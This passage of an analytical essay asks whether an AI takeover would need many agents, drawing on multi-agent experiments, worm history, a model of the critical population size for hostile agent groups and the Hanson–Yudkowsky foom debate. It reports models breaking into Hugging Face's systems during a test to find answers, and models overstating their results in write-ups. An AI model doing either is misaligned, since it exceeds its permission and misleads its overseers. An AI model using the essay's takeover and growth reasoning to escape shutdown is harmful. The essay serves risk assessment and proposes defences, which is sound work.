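Using more agents could sometimes make up for a weaker model. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. For the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, the Qwen teams got a better result on four of eight tasks and did no better on the other four. This is decent evidence that many copies of a weaker model can replace a stronger one when the gap between them is moderate and a program can pick the best result. It doesn't show that many weak models could match one that is far more capable.

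Extra agents may add nothing useful on easy work. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) reports experiments with GPT-4.1-mini, a small older model. As teams grew from 8 to 64 agents, quality stayed at about 0.95 on a scale that seems to end at 1. In another series, quality hardly changed between 64 and 256 agents, and about 45% of the agents in the largest team chose not to take part.

Hacking is closer to what an AI would need for a takeover, but there is less evidence about large teams of hackers. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) point out that OpenAI's published results for teams on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents. They also cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the number of steps an AI completed in a cyber attack rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens it used. Crawley and Tanaka use this pattern in a model of the critical population size,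 which is how many hostile agents a group would need to grow.

### Large numbers that do not work together

Two million agents can achieve less than one if nothing makes them cooperate. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents as users. The researchers posted 2,158 very difficult exam questions there, and more than 98% of the posts received no comments. On the 35 questions that received comments, the discussion reached the right answer 8.6% of the time, while two leading models working alone got 14% and 20% of the same questions right.

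Li and colleagues then made the tasks easier. They posted 103 school-level arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments, so that an agent had to combine them. Ninety-three of the posts got no reply from other agents. When agents did try to solve a problem, they were right in 11 of 12 cases. In another test, agents only had to continue a number sequence, and 70% of the posts got no reply.

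The agents could mostly do the work but had no particular reason to. MoltBook's users do not share a goal, and nobody had told them to help strangers with exam questions. The test is therefore weak evidence about what 10,000 agents could do if a company assigned them all to one problem. It is better evidence against the idea that enough instances will form a civilisation on their own.

Agents can also work badly together when each serves a different person, as most commercial agents do. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such teams with one agent that served everybody. Its 77 scenarios involved sharing a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for releasing software. Separate agents did worse in all four settings, even when they could message one another.

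In the scenarios with a shared computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. When teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

These failures were often easy to fix. When the researchers added a leader and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from about 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent. So the lack of coordination in today's fleets of commercial agents is a poor guide to how they would perform under a common plan.

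Even a team with one goal may behave differently from its members. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared one agent working alone with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The lone agent and the team each had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in the scenario if the program missed it. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it was impossible to do both.

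With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer looked after one part, so the agents were less likely to test the whole program, and those that noticed a problem more often ignored it or treated it as somebody else's job. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety, with permission to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

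A developer therefore cannot assume that a team of well-behaved instances will behave well. The same weakness could also spoil a hostile plan, if each agent did its own part and none checked that the parts fitted together. But this gives people little protection, because writing the plan down and putting one agent in charge may be enough to fix the weakness.

Leaders do not always improve a team, however. When Wang and colleagues replaced the shared forum with a manager who handed out all the work, the teams did worse on all three reported tasks than agents working alone. The workers could not talk to one another and had to wait for the manager. The leaders in the other two studies helped by setting priorities or taking responsibility for the result. Central control is not always a handicap, since in the tests by Paliskara and colleagues a leader helped even when it had the only tools for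 changing jobs. But coordination takes time and effort, as it does in human firms, and the burden can grow quickly if every finding has to pass through one manager.

### When more work does not give better results

Even when agents produce far more, the final output may grow much less. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not keep up with the increase in releases.

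Amdahl's law is one explanation. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the whole process only 1.3 times as fast, coding made up about 36% of the original work. Even instant coding would then make the whole process only about 1.6 times as fast. This estimate is rough because the 180% increase in coding speed is the top of the range, and companies may not have needed more releases. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. People still do much of this work, but a group of AIs acting without permission would not wait for them.

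AI research itself may have a similar limit. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested part of this claim for Epoch AI. They asked models to invent a training method as good as one the models had never seen, which human researchers had recently published. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

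The models could test their ideas by running experiments and measuring the results, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Extra experiments do not help much if none of them tries the right idea. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

The comparison is rather unfair to the models, because the human method was one of the successes of a large field in which many other people tried ideas that failed. Owen and Bye did not give the problem to 10,000 agents for several days, so their test cannot rule out that a much larger effort would have worked.

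Better judgement can sometimes replace many experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results on research problems chosen for them. The same coding agent ran every model's experiments, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison. If a model reached an expert's score with half the computing, Sherburn counted its judgement as twice as good.

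The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times as high as the best human experts on this measure of experiments saved (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' scores on it have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The final quality of their results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of a recent acceleration.

Those savings apply to experiments that must run one after another, where extra copies are least useful. Suppose a project needs 100 days of experiments and each depends on the result of the one before. A million copies with the same judgement would still need 100 days, while one copy with 2.3 times better judgement would need about 43 days.

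## When a few instances are enough and when numbers decide

Some kinds of damage need very few workers because whatever causes them copies itself. One person can write a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without help, and thousands of machines may have it by the next morning. If an AI could start something like that, a single instance might do as much harm as a million. Numbers matter more for an AI that has to gain computers faster than people switch them off, because it has to keep succeeding, and a large group may succeed where a small one fails.

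### Harm that copies itself

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. By early the next morning it had infected thousands of them. GAO (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, cites a press figure of about 6,000 infected computers and an estimate of 1,000 to 3,000 from a Harvard researcher, who put the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. Experts, mostly at universities, had removed the worm from most sites within two days. It destroyed no files, but computer experts said that a slightly improved version could have done so.

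Later worms did more damage. Slammer, released in January 2003, was only 376 bytes long. The number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes the worm had reached most of the roughly 75,000 vulnerable ones. It disabled cash machines and delayed flights. In June 2017 NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, and the White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. The American and British governments attributed NotPetya to the Russian military rather than a lone amateur, and the program used a tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

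The size of the source matters so little because the growth is exponential. If T is the time the number of infections takes to double, then:

infections after time t = starting infections × 2^(t/T)

Starting with 1,000 times as many infections saves only about ten doublings. That is 85 seconds for the Slammer worm, or a month for a disease whose cases double every three days. How far the harm eventually spreads depends on how many computers or people are vulnerable and how soon they get protection. COVID-19 began with one or a few human infections, and the World Health Organization estimates that it led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

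But a simple worm cannot adapt. Six months before the Slammer outbreak, Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw the worm used, and Slammer could not infect machines that had the fix. An AI agent could change its approach as people responded, but it would be much harder to copy. A model with 100 gigabytes of weights is about 270 million times the size of Slammer, and most ordinary servers lack the chips to run it at a useful speed. So a few instances might find it easier to start something that spreads like a worm than to copy themselves that widely.

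### The vulnerable world argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, for inventions that do good, or grey, for inventions that do both good and some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

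Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history of nuclear weapons. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have such weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass and metal, and they could not have kept the method secret for long because other physicists would have rediscovered it. Sooner or later people would have destroyed many cities, out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen.

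The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably solve global problems together or stop small groups from breaking the law. People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world economy that lasts over a decade.

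The number of attackers needed depends on how much harm each success does. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive then. Now suppose the same five people could instead spend the year making a biological agent that would kill billions if released in one place. Civilisation would probably last only a few years, because a single group would need to succeed only once.

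This argument also depends on numbers, but on how many people could try rather than how many work together. If 1,000 groups each had a one in 1,000 chance of carrying out such an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be 63%. With 5,000 groups, it would be over 99%. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) similarly classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as harm that a single actor can cause with an AI's help, distinct from harm that arises when many agents interact.

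AI could add to the danger by giving more people the ability to attack, or by carrying out attacks itself. Bostrom relies on the variety of human motives, but copies of one model share the same weights. A million copies may therefore add little risk if the model has no tendency to attempt an attack, but if it has one, a large share of them may try. Different instructions and experiences would make the copies vary somewhat, though probably less than people do.

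Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns that relying too much on stronger government is dangerous.

The physicist Michael Nielsen asks whether anyone will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap way for a small group with ordinary education and resources to do catastrophic damage. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he writes that nobody knew of one at the time, but that someone will probably find one eventually and that superintelligence would make that happen sooner. He accepts that this is hard to prove, because if a person can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence, and sensible people do not publish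 such descriptions anyway.

Nielsen also points out that a recipe's danger depends on the world around it. A pathogen that kills many people in one population may be harmless in another that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if a good shield already exists. Defenders can therefore prevent some catastrophes by developing protection before the threat appears, but Nielsen fears that some recipes would be too hard to defend against, no matter what else people had invented.

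No disease in modern times has come close to Bostrom's standard. The 15 million deaths from COVID-19 were about 0.2% of the world's population, and the influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 3%. A disease that killed 15% would still leave most people alive. The history of worms and epidemics is good evidence that harm from a small source can spread widely. Sienicki and Sienicki say an argument for extinction also has to show that people would fail to stop the harm or recover from it, and this history is not evidence for that.

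### Evidence from 2026

In 2026 a small team called Calif used AI to develop working attacks on PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, explains that researchers had found several bugs in 2024 but thought nobody could exploit them, so PHP's maintainers did not fix them. Calif told the PHP Foundation about its attacks, and the foundation released a fix on 21 October.

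Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts to use the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the fix. Mass attempts began soon after the fix. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts and banks in Japan had gone offline, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none of the attempts had worked.

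Four days later there was still no public report of a successful attack on a real website. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that one researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. A security firm had also withdrawn its claim that hackers had used the flaws against a European government agency. On 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and enter a network connected to the US government. The breach was serious but targeted. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the security industry had overreacted.

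The episode supports both sides. A few people with AI were enough to find a weakness in software that most of the web uses. But exploiting it widely was much harder, partly because owners set up their servers differently. The head of threat intelligence at one security firm said the whole industry had spent a week "throwing their token budgets" at the flaws, and this AI work had not led to a wave of break-ins.

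The calm also depended partly on who was able to attack. SC Media UK reports that the security firm Trail of Bits said it had an attack that worked reliably on ordinary servers, and that the firm had not released it. A hostile AI with the same ability would have had no reason not to use it.

The evidence on biology is also mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This counts against the idea that a model can turn anyone into a competent biologist, and it fits the view that much laboratory skill is never written down.

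But a trial of that size can miss a moderate effect. If the novices were split evenly and 10% succeeded without AI, more than a quarter would have had to succeed with AI for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The models were also more than a year old by the end of 2026, and the trial tested beginners, who may gain less from advice than trained biologists.

Developers have since judged their newer models more dangerous. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as reaching the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that already exist. In November the company judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted such tests would give advance warning of a sudden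 jump in ability. These judgements about risk do not show that a novice could carry out an attack with a model's help.

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the models' 17,600 actions over four days led nowhere.

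### When a group of agents grows

In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka published a mathematical model in which hostile agents try to take over computers and use them to run more agents, while people keep finding agents and shutting them down. The model counts a main agent and its subagents as one member of the group if they act as one system. New members can be fresh copies or AI systems already running elsewhere that join the group.

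In the simplest case every agent works alone. The model divides time into rounds, and uses four quantities:

- N is the number of agents.
- q is the chance that one agent's attempt to add more agents succeeds.
- κ is the average number of agents that a success adds.
- μ is the share of agents that the group loses in each round.

On average, N agents add κqN new ones in a round and lose μN, so the change is:

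change per round = N(κq − μ)

The group grows only if q is greater than μ/κ, whatever the value of N. Suppose each success adds one agent and people shut down 20% of agents every round. The group then grows only if each agent has more than a 20% chance of success per round. If the chance is only 10%, ten agents gain one and lose two on average, while 10,000 agents gain 1,000 and lose 2,000. Both groups shrink by a tenth each round, so the larger group takes longer to die out.

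These are averages, and a small group can also die out through bad luck. If agents are gained or lost one at a time, and gains are on average twice as frequent as losses, a single agent's line still dies out half the time, while a group of ten dies out about once in 1,000 times.

#### Adding teamwork

In 1932 the ecologists Warder Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in poisoned water when they were in a group than when they were alone. In some species, being in a group helps so much that a small population dies out where a larger one would grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, and Crawley and Tanaka argue that cooperating agents could have one too.

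They treat an attempt to add agents as a search through many possible sequences of actions. Going one step deeper multiplies the number of sequences by B, so it also takes about B times as much work. They assume that each extra step cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion, from F to F × e^(−ρ). If N agents share the search perfectly, they do N times the work of one. Multiplying the group by B therefore gains one step, and the chance that a joint attempt succeeds is:

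p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

N_ref is the size of a tested group, and p_ref is that group's chance of success. β equals ρ/ln B and measures how much the agents gain from working together. Each doubling of the group's size multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β).

After a joint success, every member can add κ agents on average. The group therefore grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. At the critical population size, N_crit, the two are equal:

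(1 − p_ref)(N_crit/N_ref)^(−β) = 1 − p_crit

Solving for N_crit gives:

N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

On average, a group smaller than this shrinks and a larger one grows. The formula works only if κ is greater than μ, because otherwise the group would lose members even if every attempt succeeded.

In the authors' example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time, when growth needs 20%. β is 0.035, so each doubling cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%. The chance of failure has to fall from 90% to 80%, which takes nearly five doublings, and N_crit is about 463. If β is twice as large, the threshold falls to about 86. Small changes in the other quantities matter just as much:

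| Change to the example | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| β doubles to 0.07 | 86 |
| β halves to 0.0175 | 13,400 |
| 16 agents succeed 15% of the time | 90 |
| The group loses agents 25% faster | 2,900 |
| The group loses agents twice as fast | 1.7 million |

Faster detection would therefore be a powerful defence. Doubling the rate at which people shut agents down raises the threshold more than 3,000-fold, because each extra percentage point of success takes more agents than the one before.

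Growth is also slow just above the threshold. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, a group of 1,000 grows by about 2% a round and a group of 10,000 by about 8%. A round lasts as long as one attempt, which might be minutes or weeks, so the growth rate per round does not determine how much time defenders would have.

### How far to trust the threshold

The model assumes that the supply of computers never runs low, but as hostile agents used up the easiest targets, each success would add fewer agents. If κ halved, p_crit would double and the threshold in the example would rise to 1.7 million, so a group of several thousand that had been growing would start to shrink.

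Crawley and Tanaka also assume that a success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group, so a group of 10,000 gains ten times as many as a group of 1,000. That makes sense if a single discovery lets every agent into a different computer, but not if it opens one data centre with room for 100 more agents. With the example's other numbers, a group that gained 100 agents from each success, whatever its size, would settle at about 73 members and never take off.

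The assumption of constant losses could be wrong in either direction. A large group is easier to notice, and if defenders learn to recognise one copy, they may be able to find the rest. But a large group could assign some members to hide the others, which would reduce losses.

Perfect sharing is unlikely, because agents repeat one another's work and spend time communicating. The authors tried three less favourable versions of their example:

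- If 16 times as many agents do only about seven times as much useful work, the threshold rises from 463 to about 1,714.
- If useful work levels off as the group grows, because everything has to pass through one channel or evaluator, the threshold is about 550. With a β below about 0.026, no group of any size grows.
- If crowding eventually makes agents get in one another's way, only groups of between about 761 and 2,610 grow, and larger ones shrink until they are back in that range.

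A large group could avoid that limit by splitting into smaller teams, which also worked better in experiments by Wang and colleagues.

The equation describes the average outcome, but a joint attempt succeeds or fails for everyone at once, so a typical group does worse than the average. Suppose κ is 1 and μ is 0.2. After losses, a success makes the group 80% larger and a failure makes it 20% smaller. At the threshold, the group succeeds in one round out of five on average, and five such rounds leave it at 1.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 74% of its original size. The average stays level only because a few lucky groups grow enormously. A typical group would need about 7,800 members to grow, compared with the threshold of 463 for the average. The gap is much smaller when each round changes the group less. If gains and losses are both a tenth as large, the typical group needs about 600.

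Nobody has measured a real threshold. Crawley and Tanaka say their model does not establish whether any existing group of agents is near one, and they chose the numbers in their example for illustration. The closest data come from OpenAI's tests of 1, 4 and 16 GPT-5.6 Sol agents on known software flaws, at five levels of thinking effort. Fitting the formula to those results gives a β between 0.025 and 0.069, which puts the threshold in the example anywhere from about 1,800 down to 88. Each fit uses only three group sizes, so other curves could match the data just as well and give very different predictions for large groups. The tests also did not measure whether agents could add more agents.

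### When each side is right

Yudkowsky and Soares's view that scale is unnecessary is plausible for harm that copies itself, because the AI has to succeed only once and the worm or pathogen then spreads on its own. Grace's view that power comes from whole societies fits better where each gain takes more work and people keep undoing earlier gains, as when an AI tries to keep control of computers.

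Even then, the number of agents needed depends on how good each one is. With the same β of 0.035, and again assuming that growth needs a 20% chance of success, a group needs about 136 members to grow if one agent alone succeeds 5% of the time. At 10% it needs 29, at 15% it needs 6, and at 20% a single agent is enough. Large numbers can therefore be decisive for one generation of models but unnecessary for a later one, unless defences improve as well.

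The model partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares's fallback argument, because an AI below the threshold does not have to grow to reach it if a company starts enough instances itself. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, more than 20 times the threshold in the example. But those agents were working on mathematics, and in the model a company's millions of ordinary instances count as one group only if they pursue the same goal together.

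### Population pacing

In the paper's example, a laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the group shrink and might conclude that the model was safe. The same model, with the same weights, would be dangerous in a group of 500. A test of a small group is therefore good evidence about large groups only if somebody knows how success changes with group size.

Crawley and Tanaka propose that developers gradually increase the number of cooperating agents in controlled environments and measure, at each size, how well the agents can gain computers or copy themselves. Developers would also estimate how many agents the captured computers could support and how quickly defenders would shut them down. They would use these results to estimate the critical population size, keep the groups they deploy below it, and repeat the work for every new generation of models. Crawley and Tanaka call this population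 pacing and recommend it alongside Amodei's proposal to slow the growth of the models' abilities.

The threshold would be hard to estimate precisely. Suppose a laboratory tests its 16 agents 100 times and they succeed ten times. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5% to 17.4%. Even if the laboratory knew every other number exactly, that range would put the threshold anywhere between about 40 and 1,900. More tests would narrow the range, but tests of large groups on hard tasks are expensive. A careful developer would have to stay well below its best estimate of the threshold.

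Pacing would also work only for groups that somebody controls. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can run as many agents as their computers allow, and agents from several companies could join the same group even if each company stayed below its own limit. Limiting group size would not help against harm that one agent can start, such as a worm.

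## Could one small system overpower the rest of the world?

A hostile group of agents still has to outgrow the rest of the world, which is growing too. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this makes a local takeoff very unlikely. In a local takeoff, sometimes called "foom", one small project becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined before others can catch up. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the idea in blog posts in late 2008, which MIRI later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

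### Hanson's case

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which is looking for investors. It has a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep nearly all the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success, and why the plan should sound more reasonable if the tools were AI minds.

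The closest real example Hanson knew of was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later he showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse shown in public. His team never came close to displacing anyone, and it broke up after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of makers and users.

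Hanson returned to the subject in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in a passage quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016). He describes a scenario that he thinks sounds like the plot of a comic book about a super-villain. A small team finds a big improvement in its AI's design, which quickly leads to several more. The AI becomes better than the rest of the world combined at inventing or stealing things, and takes over within days to months.

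Together with a later statement, Hanson's *AI Risk, Again* (2023), the argument is:

1. Most innovations are small, and other people soon copy the big ones.
2. A new AI project is tiny compared with the world economy.
3. The rest of the world has AI too, and uses it to innovate and to protect itself from theft.
4. A system that grows enormous has to coordinate an enormous number of parts, which is hard.
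5. To overtake everyone else, a project would therefore need an extraordinarily powerful innovation. It would have to stop rivals from using it during the whole period of growth, and also manage itself extremely well.
6. All of this is possible, but it is so far from past experience that it deserves a low probability.

Most of Hanson's evidence is for the first premise. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says the most-cited papers in any academic field get only a small share of its citations. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives also rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. He accepts that AlphaGo was a jump, but says computing had seen jumps of that size for 70 years.

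*The Age of Em* adds 15 reasons in a single paragraph. For example, Hanson writes that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in 60 years of research, and that humans seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture. But Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims less strongly than his sentences suggest.

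Hanson identifies three innovations that changed everything, leading to humans, farming and industry. In each case, he says, large parts of the world grew together, and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. The history of industry only partly supports him. Britain had about 1% of the world's people in 1750, and by 1913 its empire ruled nearly a quarter of the world's population. A small country with a head start therefore gained a great deal of power, but it took more than 150 years, and by then Germany and the United States had copied the technology and were making more steel than Britain.

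### Twenty extra doublings

Simple arithmetic shows how much a small project would have to achieve. If its output is a fraction s of the rest of the world's, it has to double log₂(1/s) more times than the rest of the world does. For a project with one-millionth of world output, a little over $100 million a year, that is about 20 extra doublings. If the project doubles every d years and the rest of the world every D years, the time it needs to catch up is:

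t = log₂(1/s) / (1/d − 1/D)

Hanson estimates that the world economy now doubles every 15 years. He expects AI to cut this to a few months or less at some point, after a transition lasting about a decade.

| Project doubles every | Rest of the world doubles every | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 15 years | 21 years |
| 3 months | 15 years | 5 years |
| Month | 15 years | 20 months |
| Month | 3 months | 2.5 years |
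| 3 months | 4 months | 20 years |

Hanson's third premise makes a great difference. A project that doubles every three months would overtake today's economy in about five years, but it would need 20 years if everyone else had AI that let them double every four months. Secrecy matters just as much. If rivals can copy the key innovation after a year, the project has to double 20 more times than they do within that year, which is one extra doubling every 18 days.

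The premise that a project starts out tiny was more convincing in 2008 than it is now. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had more than a tenth of the AI computing power running worldwide. It would need to double its computing power only about three more times than everyone else to match their combined total.

Those doublings could come from better software. In a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, one reader expects software improvements to make an AI 10 to 1,000 times more capable before it needs new hardware, and worries about a roughly hundredfold gain within 6 to 12 months. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, half of what a project with a millionth of the world's output needs. But a tenfold gain would be enough for a company with OpenAI's share of the world's chips, if nobody else's software improved in the meantime.

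That company would still have matched the world only in computing power, with no more factories, farmland or soldiers than before. But an AI that steals does not have to produce everything it gains, and each computer it takes from somebody else also reduces what it has to match.

### Brains as a precedent

Yudkowsky's main historical example is the human brain. His *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have watched life on Earth but never seen intelligence. One predicts that brains will eventually design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as ten years. The other replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind. The sceptic adds that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with early humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas.

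The sceptic's argument sounds sensible but is completely wrong. Yudkowsky meant the analogy to show how absurd the effects of intelligence would have seemed beforehand. He admitted in the comments that it was only a surface analogy, and that if it proved anything, the debate would be over.

Hanson answered that better brains gave humans a lasting advantage because one species cannot pass useful genes to another. Among humans, innovations spread by imitation and conversation, which limits how much the first inventor gains. He asked what would stop an AI's innovations from spreading the same way.

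Yudkowsky replied that the important improvements would be to the AI's own mind. People can buy better tools but cannot install a better algorithm in their cortex, so humans would be left out even if AIs traded such improvements with one another. Hanson asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the other AIs, and why an unfriendly AI would use them to fight rather than trade.

Yudkowsky's answer gives good reason to expect AIs as a group to leave humans behind, as humans left chimpanzees behind, but little reason to expect one AI to leave all the others behind. The difference matters to Hanson, who thinks people would do well in an economy of many competing AIs. He expects some AI ventures to escape their owners' control, as some generals seize power today, but thinks each would be a small part of the whole. His view assumes that humans would keep their property in an economy they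 no longer understand or run.

Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead, such as how many rivals it has, how easily they can copy it, how much depends on a few crucial design choices, and whether winning once makes it easier to win again. Yudkowsky accepted all of them but put more weight on how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to improve itself. He also pointed out that an AI that took over all the poorly defended computers on the internet might then defend them against other AIs. Other AIs could not share those computers as they could share a good design, because only one AI at a time can control a given computer.

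*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the 2023 statement, objects to using historical growth rates at all. It argues that anyone estimating the damage from a 100-megaton bomb would work out what the bomb does, not look at how fast economies have changed in the past. The reply also says that a superintelligence could build its own productive economy from scratch, whatever human competitors did, and could easily coordinate its own parts.

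Hanson responded in the comments that an AI becomes superintelligent only after the explosion, so its superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and stop its early growth. This is a strong point, and it also applies to coordination and secrecy, because the system has to manage both before it is far cleverer than everyone else. Another commenter answered that owners could easily miss an ordinary AI's early growth, because they had no good measure of dangerous abilities and no mechanism to stop training when a model acquired them. Developers now test their models much more, but that did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

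### Copies and employees

Hanson's fourth premise comes from experience with large organisations. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it on the market. Organising is expensive because information gets lost or arrives late, and because people want different things. Managers, for example, use their positions to enrich themselves at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers. Hanson takes the size of these gains as a rough measure of how hard organisations are to control.

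Copies of one model might avoid much of the conflict. They do not ask for salaries or compete for promotion, and a developer can change the model itself through training until its copies work well together, which an employer cannot do with human staff. But copies with the same weights can have different goals. If each copy's main goal were to keep itself running, the copies would have many reasons to compete. In the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, copies that served different people wasted resources that a single agent used well.

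Copying does less to solve the problem of sharing information. A group of 10,000 has about 50 million pairs, so most members cannot talk to most others. If each manager directs ten others, the group needs 1,111 managers in four layers. If each layer passes on 95% of the important information in a report, about 81% reaches the top. If AIs pass on 99.9% at each layer, more than 99% does. An AI can hand over a complete record of its work, which a human employee cannot do, but the manager still has to read ten records and work out what is important.

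In experiments with agent teams, dividing a large group into small teams helped, which suggests that the problem exists but can be managed. Running something as varied as an economy would be much harder than proving a theorem, particularly under attack.

However, copies of an AI would only have to coordinate better than their opponents, which would be companies and governments with competing interests. Some of these might prefer to make a deal with the AI.

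### The conquistadors

In the early 1500s, a few small groups of Europeans quickly defeated much larger societies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that these conquests make it more plausible that a small AI could take over the world. He was responding to the view that a takeover needs more strength than everyone else combined.

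| Leader | European force | Opponents | Local support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 men at first, about 1,000 in the final assault | The Aztec empire, with several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors in the final assault |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 men | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Inca generals, and emperors who ruled as puppets |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 men | Ports and empires around the Indian Ocean | Allies from local conflicts |

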